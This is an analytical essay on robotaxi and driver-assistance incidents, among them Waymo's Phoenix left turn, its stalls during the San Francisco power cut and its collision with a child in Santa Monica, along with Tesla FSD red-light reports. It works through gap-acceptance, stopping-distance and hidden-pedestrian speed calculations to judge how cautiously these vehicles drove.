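On March 7, 2026, passengers in Phoenix filmed their Waymo trying to turn left across eight lanes. Autoblog's *Waymo Robotaxi Tries to Cross 8 Lanes* (2026) gives the fullest account. The car inched forward without waiting for a large enough gap. It crossed two lanes and stopped suddenly in the path of traffic from the left, although there seemed to be enough space to reach the median. The approaching drivers eventually stopped and let it through. At the median, it waited for traffic from the other side and merged when it was safe.

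The Auto Wire infers that the system estimated it had enough time and space to complete the turn. The sudden stop makes that doubtful as a full explanation, because a vehicle that still judged the gap long enough would have continued to the median. The software may have revised its estimate of an approaching car's speed, or detected a car it had missed. It may also have planned from the start to creep out until someone gave way. Creeping doesn't rule out a missed car here, because drivers also edge forward to get a better view.

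If measurements show that the approaching cars held a steady speed until the Waymo stopped, a change in the software's estimate is a more likely cause than a change in the traffic. Waymo refunded the ride and told the passenger that it was "looking into the matter", but Autoblog reports no cause.

The cautious alternative was to wait at the edge for a gap long enough to reach the median in one movement, as the car did on the second half of the road. Autoblog also asks why the navigation system couldn't find a less dangerous route. Choosing a right turn followed by a U-turn, or a junction with a traffic light, minutes earlier would have avoided the problem.

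The driving policy probably has trouble with crossings that the car can't safely stop partway through. Stopping is normally the safe response to doubt, and a policy that repeats its comparison many times a second can stop whenever a collision starts to look possible. But after crossing two lanes, the car has no safe place to stop until it reaches the median, so the policy has to account for this before the car sets off.

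In June 2022, a driverless Cruise vehicle stopped midway through a left turn and was hit by another car. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the other car approached at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The Cruise software predicted that the car would turn right, into the Cruise vehicle's path, so a safety feature called the "reflexive planner" braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The other car went straight instead and hit the right rear of the stopped vehicle.

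The cause here was a wrong but understandable prediction, since the other car was in a right-turn lane. The police report found the speeding driver most at fault, and Cruise said this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic without a green arrow. But the earlier choice to turn is still open to criticism, because the other driver was already breaking the rules by doing 40 mph in a 25 mph lane. A defensive driver who noticed the speed in time would have let the car pass before turning, whichever way it was going. Cruise said its updated software would have chosen a path that avoided the crash, but this was the company's own assessment.

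### Teslas at red lights and in the wrong lane

The largest official collection of reports of mistakes at intersections concerns Level 2 cars. On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), covering an estimated 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) groups the reports by behaviour.

| Alleged behaviour with FSD engaged | Complaints | Media reports | SGO reports |
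|---|---|---|---|
| Going through a red light, not stopping fully or misreading the signal | 18 | 1 | 6 |
| Entering opposing lanes, crossing a double yellow line or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 1 | 4 |

Some reports allege more than one of these, so the rows can't be added to get a total. NHTSA counted 58 incidents altogether, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. All six SGO reports about red lights describe a crash with another vehicle in the junction, and four of those crashes caused injuries.

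In at least some of the red-light incidents, the car appeared to stop completely and then drive into the junction while the light was still red. This suggests that the software had not missed the junction. It may have taken a green light for another lane as its own, or treated the red light like a stop sign. In a Level 2 car, the driver may also have pressed the accelerator.

Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a cause specific to that place, such as an unusual signal position or a map error. If the software misread signals at random, the mistakes would probably be scattered across the country. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action at the junction, but this doesn't identify the cause, since Tesla could have corrected a map or changed how the software reads that signal.

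A Tesla's screen can help separate these explanations because it displays the signals the car has detected. If the light is red and the screen shows green, the software has misread the light. If both are red and the car goes anyway, the fault is more likely in the decision to go. A passenger's video is therefore much more useful if it shows both the road and the screen, although the display may not exactly match what the driving software uses.

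In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent on December 3, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. The timeline must include how the software classified each signal and whether it did so correctly, any conflict with map data, the planned response, the warnings given, and what the driver did with the pedals and steering wheel. An outside analyst could request the same information from any company.

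The agency also wants to know whether an attentive driver could have intervened, which is the central question at Level 2. Suppose a Tesla waiting at a red light pulls away at 2 metres per second squared. Highway designers allow drivers 2.5 seconds to perceive and react, and in that time the car travels more than 6 metres. The driver remains legally responsible, but supervision is much harder when a car that seems to have stopped correctly sets off without warning.

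By December 3, NHTSA had 62 complaints, up from 44 in October, although publicity about the investigation may explain part of the rise. The case was still a preliminary evaluation, with no finding of a defect. NHTSA did upgrade a different Tesla investigation in 2026, but that one concerns sun glare, fog and dust, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. The upgrade is therefore not a finding about red lights.

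Pulling away on red is also a different mistake from entering late. Suppose a car is going 35 mph when the light turns yellow, and the yellow lasts 3.5 seconds. With a one-second response and comfortable braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, the car needs about 52 metres to stop. If it keeps its speed, it covers 55 metres in 3.5 seconds. From 50 metres, it can reach the line before the red. From 60 metres, it would reach the line a third of a second after the light turned red, even though it had room to stop comfortably.

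The cautious rule at a yellow light is to stop whenever comfortable braking is enough, unless a driver close behind makes that dangerous. A policy that gives too much weight to progress, or overestimates the yellow time left, will sometimes enter the intersection late. The Waymo that continued on yellow before the Los Angeles rear-end crash may have faced this choice between stopping and continuing, but its distance from the line is unknown. The Tesla reports are not evidence for or against Level 4 robotaxis.

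### Drivers who may not stop

A driver on a main road has to trust cross traffic to obey stop signs, since traffic could not flow otherwise, but must also judge when to stop trusting another driver. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Model 3, a Level 2 vehicle, ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed Stephen Field, who was 82. Tesla's own data confirm that driver assistance was on.

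Required deceleration is a workable way to judge whether an approaching driver will stop. A car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph can stop comfortably if it begins braking 26 metres before the line. If it is still doing 30 mph at 13 metres, stopping would require a deceleration of 6.9 metres per second squared, about the limit on a dry road. A robotaxi that reacts only when stopping is physically impossible has about one second before the car crosses the line, compared with about two if it reacts when comfortable braking is no longer enough. Braking gently during the extra second, at 2 metres per second squared, slows the robotaxi by only 4 or 5 mph.

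The 2019 Waymo video raises the same issue at very low speed. The minivan waited while the other car was moving beside it in the oncoming lane, then turned in front of that car once it had stopped. brad objected that a car stopped at a junction usually sets off again soon, and that this driver had already flagrantly broken the rules. He wanted the minivan to wait a few seconds, then go slowly and cross the other car's path as late as possible.

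Commenters made two good replies. One was that a driver starting from a standstill would have had time to react to the van. The other was that a longer pause would have been more dangerous, because it would have suggested that the van was giving up its turn. Whether the turn was reasonable depends on what the software assumed, which can't be determined from the video. The turn was reasonable if the software was ready to stop the van again, but safe only by luck if the software treated the other car as certain to stay still.

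Assuming the worst too confidently can also cause a crash. On April 8, 2025, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas. Zoox explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) that at speeds above 40 mph its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" about a car creeping out of a driveway. It expected the car to continue into the robotaxi's lane and planned a path accordingly. If the car stopped instead, the robotaxi might be unable to respond in time.

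Slowing down early would have been sensible whether the car came out or stopped, but a path planned around one outcome could be wrong for the other. The Cruise software also relied on a single predicted outcome when it braked for a right turn that did not happen. Defensive driving requires the vehicle to keep a safe response available for each plausible outcome until it is clear which one is happening. Zoox paused its driverless operations after the crash, kept routes above 40 mph closed until it had a fix, and had updated all its vehicles on public roads by April 17.

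In at least one public example, a robotaxi responded well to another driver breaking the rules. *Watch Waymo avoid a truck running a red light* (Wessling, 2022) describes a driverless Waymo entering a Phoenix junction on green as a truck approached from the right. The Waymo slowed to a stop, and the truck ran the red light. A vehicle that relied only on having the right of way might have been hit.

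The clip is weaker evidence of anticipation than of a good reaction. It would show anticipation only if the Waymo began slowing while the truck could still have stopped, and Wessling gives no speeds or distances. Waymo's co-chief executive also chose to publish the clip. The Chandler simulations are broader evidence of anticipation because Waymo's software avoided many of those crashes without urgent braking or steering, although not all of them were red-light cases.

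### Robotaxis that block one another

In December 2025, a video of three Waymos stuck on a San Francisco street got more than 4.4 million views. The man filming called it a "standoff". Zhou (2025), in *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, reports that one car was facing uphill and had touched another, which was apparently coming out of a driveway. The third was trying to go down the road but couldn't get past them.

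Waymo said that two empty vehicles had "made minor contact at a low speed" during a multi-point turn on a congested dead-end street. Its staff drove them away manually. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, told Zhou that automated vehicles follow rigid rules where people would use eye contact, which can cause hesitation when several of these vehicles meet.

Banafa's explanation is plausible for deadlocks in general, but the video doesn't establish it here. The recording begins after the contact, when the cars ought to have stopped anyway. The relevant choice is the earlier one that led two cars from the same fleet to touch, and nobody outside Waymo has seen it. Either car may have failed to detect the other's corner at close range. Each may also have predicted that the other would wait. It would have been more cautious for one of them to stay well back until the other had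 finished turning.

Zhou also describes a video from November 2024 that looks more like a true deadlock. Two Waymos were stuck behind an Amazon van. A third, coming the other way, had stopped while trying to pass the van, and a fourth was waiting behind the third.

Two cars running the same driving policy can get stuck because they behave alike. Suppose both wait three seconds, start to move, notice the other moving and stop. They will then repeat this indefinitely. Human drivers break the tie because one is more impatient or waves the other through. Software could break it with a random delay. If each car picks a wait of between two and six seconds, there is a 56% chance that one will start at least a second before the other, and a 92% chance that this will happen within three attempts. The fleet operator could also have one car reverse. Both remedies require the designers to treat a meeting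 between two robotaxis differently from a meeting with a human.

### Dark signals in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of customers in San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Fortune (2025) describes videos of some Waymos that stopped with their hazard lights blinking and didn't cross, and others that stopped in the middle of intersections while drivers swerved around them.

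Waymo's vehicles had a sensible rule to treat junctions with dark signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked remote assistance to confirm the choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and left some vehicles waiting. The company had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller.

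In an invented example, the agents available for one city can answer 40 questions a minute. If the cars send 30 a minute, each car waits only briefly. If they send 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting and a new question takes five minutes to reach an agent. The rule worked in smaller outages because few cars needed help at once, but in a citywide power cut, hundreds of cars sent the same question at once.

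Reports of the scale differ because people counted different things. The Voice of San Francisco quotes Waymo data from a March 2026 city hearing that showed 1,593 stoppages, and a company spokesperson said that just over 800 robotaxis entered the affected area. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, adds that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing stoppages with vehicles. Dividing the stoppages by the 7,000 crossings wouldn't give a failure rate, because a car could stop for two minutes and then cross successfully, and some stops may have been away from signals.

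According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve Waymos manually at least 63 times. At least three of the vehicles hindered emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes. City staff made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

Outsiders proposed several other causes. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that the vehicles might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives lost mobile service as the cause, but also reports Waymo's statement that the system was overwhelmed.

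Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the hearing that the cars coped early on and that delays grew into the evening. That timing fits a backlog of requests, but it would also fit mobile masts running out of backup power. The two explanations call for different remedies, since extra agents can't help a car that has no connection. Records of when each request left the car and when each answer arrived would distinguish them. Waymo is probably right about the main cause, because only Waymo has those records and it accepted blame for a weakness in its own procedures, but cars at some junctions may also have lost their connections.

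Neither explanation justifies stopping in the middle of a junction. A cautious driver who is unsure about a dark signal waits behind the line or pulls over. Smith writes that a vehicle that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as Level 3 instead of Level 4, because it hasn't brought itself to a safe state.

Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for federal rules requiring backup remote staff, while Koopman wanted proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Waymo mainly chose to reduce its cars' need for remote advice. Jain explained at the hearing that by March Waymo could tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars did not need to contact remote assistance at dark signals. This removes the bottleneck,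 but also a remote check that Waymo once considered worthwhile.

Waymos were involved in gridlock again on July 4, 2026, and the mayor then asked California for tighter rules during major events and emergencies. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) links the gridlock to the holiday celebrations, not to dark signals, so it doesn't show that the December repair failed.

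### The price of waiting

The Phoenix car went too early and the San Francisco cars waited too long. A policy that waits for certainty blocks traffic, and one that accepts small gaps relies on other people to brake. The two risks can be compared with a simple rule for accepting a gap:

go if time until the next car arrives ≥ time to clear + safety margin

Suppose a robotaxi is waiting to cross the near half of an eight-lane road. It has to travel about 21 metres before its rear clears the fourth lane. Starting from rest and accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, it needs √(2 × 21 / 2), or about 4.6 seconds. With a one-second margin, the smallest acceptable gap is 5.6 seconds.

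If the approaching cars arrive at random, the average wait for a gap of at least T seconds is:

average wait = (e^(qT) − 1) / q − T

A gap exceeds T with probability e^(−qT), where q is the number of cars arriving per second. The number of gaps the robotaxi must turn down therefore rises exponentially as T grows.

The last column in the table below covers a failure like the one in Phoenix. The robotaxi brakes to a stop across the lanes three seconds after setting off. The driver of the next car, travelling at 45 mph, responds one second later.

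| Smallest gap accepted | Average wait, 900 cars an hour | Average wait, 1,800 cars an hour | Braking the other driver needs if the robotaxi stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 3 seconds | 9 seconds | Cannot stop in time |
| 5.6 seconds | 7 seconds | 25 seconds | 6.3 m/s² |
| 7 seconds | 12 seconds | 57 seconds | 3.4 m/s² |
| 10 seconds | 35 seconds | 285 seconds | 1.7 m/s² |

With a 4-second gap, the other driver has to slow down even if the robotaxi crosses perfectly. A 5.6-second gap looks safe in theory, but if the robotaxi hesitates, the other driver must brake almost as hard as a dry road allows. With a 7-second gap, comfortable braking is enough after the same hesitation. Seven seconds seems a reasonable defensive standard because it allows for one mistake by the robotaxi without requiring anyone else to make an emergency stop, though on the busier road it more than doubles the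 wait compared with 5.6 seconds. Requiring 10 seconds would hold up everyone behind the robotaxi for nearly five minutes on average.

Real traffic often arrives in bunches from the previous signal, which leaves longer gaps than this formula assumes. The right margin also depends on how reliably the vehicle completes a turn once it has started, and a policy that often stops halfway needs a much larger margin.

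The OnCue simulations showed a similar trade-off between collisions and progress, but they involved hidden hazards, so we can't use them to tell how long a planner should wait for a gap in traffic it can see.

Waiting can also cause crashes. In 2019, brad noted that Waymo's vehicles had sometimes hesitated at a light and been hit from behind by drivers who expected them to go. The hesitation contributed even if the driver behind was legally at fault. Crash rates are needed to compare how often this happens with how often vehicles crash because they go too early.

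A vehicle can also avoid the trade-off by choosing another route. At 1,800 cars an hour, a robotaxi following the 7-second rule takes almost a minute on average just to reach the median, and then has to find a gap in the other four lanes. A detour of a minute or two to a junction with a left-turn arrow might take no longer and would not make anyone brake.

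## Hidden people and the choice of speed

A driver passing a line of stopped cars may not see a pedestrian until a second before impact, so the outcome depends heavily on the speed the driver had already chosen. In one of the best documented robotaxi cases of this kind, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026.

### What happened on 24th Street

At about 8:30 on a Friday morning, the Waymo let a passenger out at a stop sign in front of an elementary school on Pearl Street. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), it then turned left onto 24th Street with nobody on board and drove north. Five cars were queuing in the southbound lane for the stop sign at Pearl Street. The girl got out of the fifth car by its right rear door, moved towards its front and crossed quickly through the gap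 behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo was going 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its front-right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

The Waymo was passing the queue from front to back, so the Suburban was between it and the girl. Her door opened on the far side of her car, where the Waymo's sensors may have been unable to detect it. The Waymo hit her near its right headlight as she crossed from its left, so she had almost got past it.

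The first accounts described a different scene. When NHTSA opened its investigation on January 28, it wrote that the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* summarised this as a "parked SUV", while Waymo mentioned only a tall SUV that had stopped. The NTSB's March account of a queue is the better evidence because it drew on video from the Waymo and a school surveillance camera. There may still have been double-parked cars elsewhere on the street.

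This changes what a cautious driver should have noticed. A double-parked SUV is a single obstruction, and a driver might give it extra room. In a queue outside a school at drop-off time, children may get out of any of the cars and run through the gaps between them. But a queue at a stop sign is also ordinary traffic, and drivers don't slow to walking pace beside every one. The school and the time of day made this queue different, and the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger there.

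### Whether the Waymo was speeding

The Waymo hit the girl where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* (2026), written after a visit to the school, says that the Waymo was speeding because it was doing 17 mph in a 15 mph zone, but the location the NTSB later published contradicts this. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues more carefully that the Waymo was probably over the limit a few moments before the collision.

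That is possible, but the Waymo could also have obeyed both limits. The impact was 40 feet (about 12 metres) past the end of the slower zone. If the girl came into view about 5 metres before the point of impact, the Waymo had already travelled about 7 metres past the zone. Speeding up from 15 to 17 mph over that distance takes a gentle acceleration of about 0.9 metres per second squared, and the Waymo had recently started from a stop sign.

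Driving at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone is not good evidence of caution. The policy may have set that speed because of the school, or the car may still have been accelerating to 25 mph. The NTSB has not published the car's speed over the preceding seconds.

NHTSA is investigating whether the Waymo used "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. It asked Waymo how the company maps school zones and sets speeds in them, how often each vehicle has driven through one, and how the software recognises groups of children. It also asked for video of the 30 seconds before each reportable crash, with the vehicle's speed, its planned path and its predictions about other road users. The public copy of Waymo's reply contains the questions but no answers.

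By early October 2026, neither agency appeared to have published a finding on the cause. Santa Monica Next reported that the NTSB said the system had responded within its programmed capabilities, but the NTSB's preliminary account does not include this judgement.

### The argument over 14 mph

Waymo claims that a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, while its own vehicle hit her at under 6 mph. This claim apparently rests on the NIEON model, in which the human driver travels at the same speed as the Waymo until a conflict begins. Waymo is therefore comparing two drivers who both approached at 17 mph.

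The Robot Report notes that the 14 mph figure is hard to verify because Waymo hasn't released a video. Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that Waymo should share it, partly to show what the child was doing before she emerged. If part of her was visible over or between the cars for half a second before that, both the Waymo and an attentive human driver would have had longer to respond than Waymo's account suggests.

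Koopman objects to the comparison itself. He describes a child coming out between vehicles at drop-off as an ordinary event, "a Friday at school dropoff". He also thinks Waymo should arguably have kept away from schools while it was under criticism for passing stopped school buses. In a footnote, he admits that nobody outside Waymo knows whether the car adjusted to the setting, but he gives the company no credit for this because it would presumably have said so if it had. That is a reasonable guess about a company that had just published a flattering comparison, but it is weak evidence of what the car did.

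Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, counters in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymos follow the speed limit, unlike many humans in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more. He is right about the effect of speed, but he gives no speed measurements for this street. College Towns suggests that 20 mph is about the most a reasonable driver could reach between the closely spaced stop signs around the school, and that drivers at drop-off should be creeping. Its visit was on a Saturday, so it couldn't show how parents drive on a school morning.

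Police said the girl had crossed away from an available crosswalk and an on-duty crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. That may matter for legal fault, but it does little to excuse a fast approach, since children who ignore crosswalks are one reason to slow down near a school.

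### How much a slower approach would have helped

Waymo's published speeds are enough for a rough calculation. It is an illustration, not a reconstruction, and it assumes steady braking of 8 metres per second squared and a Waymo response time of 0.3 seconds. The distance a car covers while slowing from one speed to another is:

distance = (starting speed² − final speed²) / (2 × deceleration)

1. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres.
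2. Slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 metres. The attentive human therefore began braking 2 metres later than the Waymo, which at 17 mph means 0.26 seconds later.
3. The Waymo travelled 2.3 metres during its response time. Adding the 3.2 metres of braking, the girl came into view about 5.4 metres before the point of impact.
4. The human's response time was 0.3 + 0.26 seconds, or about 0.56 seconds.

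With those distances and times fixed, only the approach speed needs to change.

| Approach speed | Waymo, responding in 0.3 seconds | Attentive human, responding in 0.56 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits her at 21 mph | Hits her at 25 mph, before braking |
| 20 mph | Hits her at 13 mph | Hits her at 19 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.6 metres short | Hits her at 10 mph |
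| 13 mph | Stops 1.6 metres short | Just stops in time |

The Waymo would have stopped in time from about 16 mph, only 1 mph slower than it was going. Such a small difference would have been enough because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last metre or so. At 6 mph, the Waymo needed only another 45 centimetres to stop.

The table supports both Riggs and Koopman. A human doing the legal 25 mph would have hit the girl much harder than the Waymo did, even with perfect attention. But a human approaching at less than about 14 mph would have hit her more gently than the Waymo did, or not at all, so Waymo's claim to have done better than an attentive human is true only if that human would have been going faster than that. Koopman's careful driver might well have been slower, but nobody seems to have published measurements of how fast careful drivers pass that queue.

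These thresholds don't depend much on the assumptions. If the Waymo responded in 0.1 to 0.6 seconds and braked at 6 to 8 metres per second squared, it would still have stopped in time from about 16 mph, and the human from between 12 and 14 mph. If the Waymo hit her at 4 mph instead of 6, its threshold rises to between 16 and 17 mph.

The calculation ignores the time that brakes take to reach full force, but that delay has roughly the same effect as a slightly longer response time. It also treats the girl as standing still, whereas a slower car would have arrived later and given her more time to get clear. At a running speed of 3 metres per second, she would have covered another 30 centimetres in a tenth of a second, and she was already near the far side of the car. The true thresholds may therefore be a little higher.

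16 mph was not necessarily a safe speed for that street, because no driver could have known beforehand that a child would appear 5.4 metres ahead. If she had appeared 3 metres ahead, the Waymo would have hit her even if it had been travelling at 13 mph.

### A safe speed past a hidden space

The usual rule is to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance you can see is clear. This works well on a bend or at the crest of a hill. Beside a row of stopped cars, though, the clear distance shrinks to nothing as a moving car draws level with each gap, so a driver who followed the rule literally would have to stop at every one.

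Someone who steps out of a gap still needs time to cross the space between the stopped cars and the moving one. If this takes long enough, the moving car can either stop or get past first. The highest speed at which this always works is:

speed = 2 × deceleration × (side gap / pedestrian's speed − response time)

The pedestrian reaches the car's path in a time equal to the side gap divided by the pedestrian's speed. If the car travels at least its stopping distance in that time, it is safe whenever the pedestrian appears. A pedestrian who appears farther away than the stopping distance leaves the car room to stop, and one who appears closer reaches its path after the front of the car has passed. Setting the distance travelled equal to the stopping distance and dividing both by the car's speed gives the formula.

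With the same braking and 0.3-second response as before, the highest safe speeds are:

| Side gap | Pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second | Child running at 3 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 15 mph | 1 mph |
| 1.5 metres | 28 mph | 7 mph |
| 2 metres | 40 mph | 13 mph |

Where a child may run out, moving over by an extra metre raises the safe speed from 1 mph to 13 mph. Drivers who respond more slowly need the space even more. For a human who takes 0.56 seconds to respond, no speed is safe at a gap of 1 metre, and the limit at 2 metres is under 4 mph.

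The formula leaves out a pedestrian who runs into the side of the car. It is also impractical as a speed limit, because traffic would hardly move if everyone drove at 1 mph past every parked car in case a child was behind it. Drivers who go faster accept some risk, which depends on how likely somebody is to come out, how close they would be and how hard the car would hit them. Driving at 25 mph past parked cars may be reasonable on an empty street at midnight, but it is much harder to defend outside a school at 8:30 in the morning.

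### How planners allow for people they can't see

A driving policy has to make this judgement in software, and engineers have several ways to do it.

One approach is for the software to mark the areas its sensors can't see and place an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of each, for example in the gap behind the Suburban. It gives this person a speed and a probability of stepping out, then scores its options almost as if the person were real. If someone supplies sensible probabilities, the planner can choose a higher speed at midnight than at drop-off.

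The planner also needs a weight for the harm of a collision. Suppose that slowing down past a queue adds 4 seconds to the trip, and that the designers count hitting a pedestrian as being as bad as 1,000 hours of delay. A thousand hours is 3.6 million seconds, so the planner will slow down if doing so reduces the chance of a collision by more than 1 in 900,000. If the designers had chosen 10 hours, the planner would slow down only for a reduction of more than 1 in 9,000. The same software could therefore pass a school slowly or at full speed, depending on a weight that the public is unlikely to see.

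Another method replaces probabilities with the reachable set, which is every place that a hidden person could reach by each future moment. If children run at up to 3 metres per second, this set extends 3 metres from the hidden area after one second. The car may only follow a path on which it can always stop before entering the set. This provides a guarantee, which is attractive to anyone who has to certify the car, but it holds only for people who move no faster than the software assumes. The method can also make the car crawl, as the 1 mph entry in the table shows.

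Memory can make reachable sets less restrictive. If the sensors saw that a gap was empty half a second ago, a runner can have moved at most 1.5 metres into it since, so the planner can rule out part of the space it can no longer see. This works badly beside a queue of cars at a school, because a new pedestrian can climb out of one of them.

A third approach is to let a neural network learn caution from examples. If careful drivers slow down near schools at drop-off, a network trained on their driving may learn to do the same without representing a hidden child. It could pick up cues that engineers would struggle to write down, such as a parent turning round to talk to someone in the back seat. But it can also learn bad habits from human drivers, and recordings of ordinary driving contain very few children running into the road. Designers can add such cases in simulation if they think of the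 right situations. An outside reviewer also can't easily find out what assumptions such a network encodes about a particular gap.

The 2026 hill-crest simulation supports planning for hidden road users, but the *OnCue* tests suggest that sophisticated methods aren't always best. In those tests, a planner that was simply conservative collided less than an occlusion-aware one. A planner can carefully calculate what might be behind a van and still drive too fast if its assumptions about the hidden space are too optimistic.

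None of this shows whether the Waymo allowed for a hidden child on 24th Street. Waymo could test this by replaying its logs with the school and queue removed. If the car would have driven at the same speed without them, it was not adjusting to them.

### The cost in travel time

Slowing down for a short stretch adds very little time to a trip. If each car in the Santa Monica queue took up 7 metres of road, the queue was 35 metres long. Passing it at 13 mph instead of 17 would have taken about 1.4 seconds longer. Slowing from 25 to 15 mph for 50 metres, with gentle braking before and gentle acceleration after, adds about 4 seconds.

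Slowing down everywhere would make trips much longer. A 5-kilometre trip takes about 7.5 minutes at a steady 25 mph and more than 14 minutes at 13 mph, before any stops. Passengers and the drivers behind would notice the difference, so the planner has to choose where to slow down. Schools are an easy case because their locations and drop-off times are known in advance. A company could cap its vehicles' speed on those few streets for an hour a day with almost no effect on overall travel times, and it could do so before working out where else its vehicles should slow down.

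Late braking can also injure people inside the car. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (2026), which relays workplace injury data obtained by TechCrunch, reports at least 24 injuries to test drivers in Waymo and Zoox vehicles from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. One Waymo braked so hard for children that the test driver needed 175 days off work. The braking may have been necessary by then, and some hard stops happen because the software detects something that isn't there. But slowing down beforehand where children are likely protects the people inside as well. The Waymo in Santa Monica was empty, so its emergency stop couldn't injure a passenger.

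### A car door in San Francisco

Six days before the Santa Monica collision, a Zoox robotaxi hit the driver's door of a parked car near 15th and Mission Streets in San Francisco. The hidden hazard was a movement by someone inside the car, whom a passing driver may be able to see through the window. Mission Local (2026) identifies the car as a 1977 Cadillac Coupe DeVille and cites the driver's manager as saying that the collision smashed the driver's hand. O'Kane (2026) reports in *San Francisco Police Department investigating Zoox collision with a parked car* that the collision happened at about 2 pm on January 17 and that police opened an investigation.

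Zoox's claim that contact was unavoidable depends on how long the door had been open before impact, which the other accounts don't make clear. Mission Local describes the driver both as getting out of the car and as trying to open the door, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1540* describes a collision with an "open" door. If the door opened two seconds before impact, a robotaxi travelling at 20 mph would have been almost 18 metres away. It would have needed less than 8 metres to stop, given the response time and braking assumed for the Waymo. If the door opened half a second before impact, the robotaxi could not have stopped in time from that speed.

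Side space matters even more with a door than with a pedestrian, because a door has a limited reach. Suppose this one extends 1.2 metres when fully open. A robotaxi that passes 1.3 metres from the car cannot hit it at any speed. At 0.6 metres, the robotaxi has to rely on slowing down, and if the edge of the door moves outwards at 1 metre per second, the same formula gives a highest safe speed of about 11 mph.

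A photograph in Mission Local shows the robotaxi with shattered glass on its windows. The door may have hit its side, in which case the front had already passed and braking would have helped little. Moving over beforehand could still have prevented the collision. Zoox's recordings probably show whether the lane width and the traffic beside the robotaxi left it room to do so, and whether its sensors could detect someone in the driver's seat, which would have given it a reason to move over.

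## School buses, closed roads and whether a software fix worked

Children who get off a school bus often cross the road in front of it, where the bus can hide them from drivers. On most streets, drivers have to judge how much to slow down for people they may not see. But Texas law requires drivers approaching a stopped school bus that is showing its stop signals to stop and stay stopped, and other states have similar rules. This makes it unusually easy to judge whether a robotaxi acted correctly, but it is much harder to find out why Waymo's cars kept driving past school buses and whether the company's software fix worked.

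### From the Atlanta video to the recall

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus, according to KIOS's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17. According to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then turned across the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove along the whole left side, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA had only this report, but Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had probably been others.

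Waymo said that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle and that the car kept a safe distance from the children, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* The angle could explain why the car set off, but it is a less convincing explanation for the next few seconds, when the car drove down the side of the bus that carries the stop arm.

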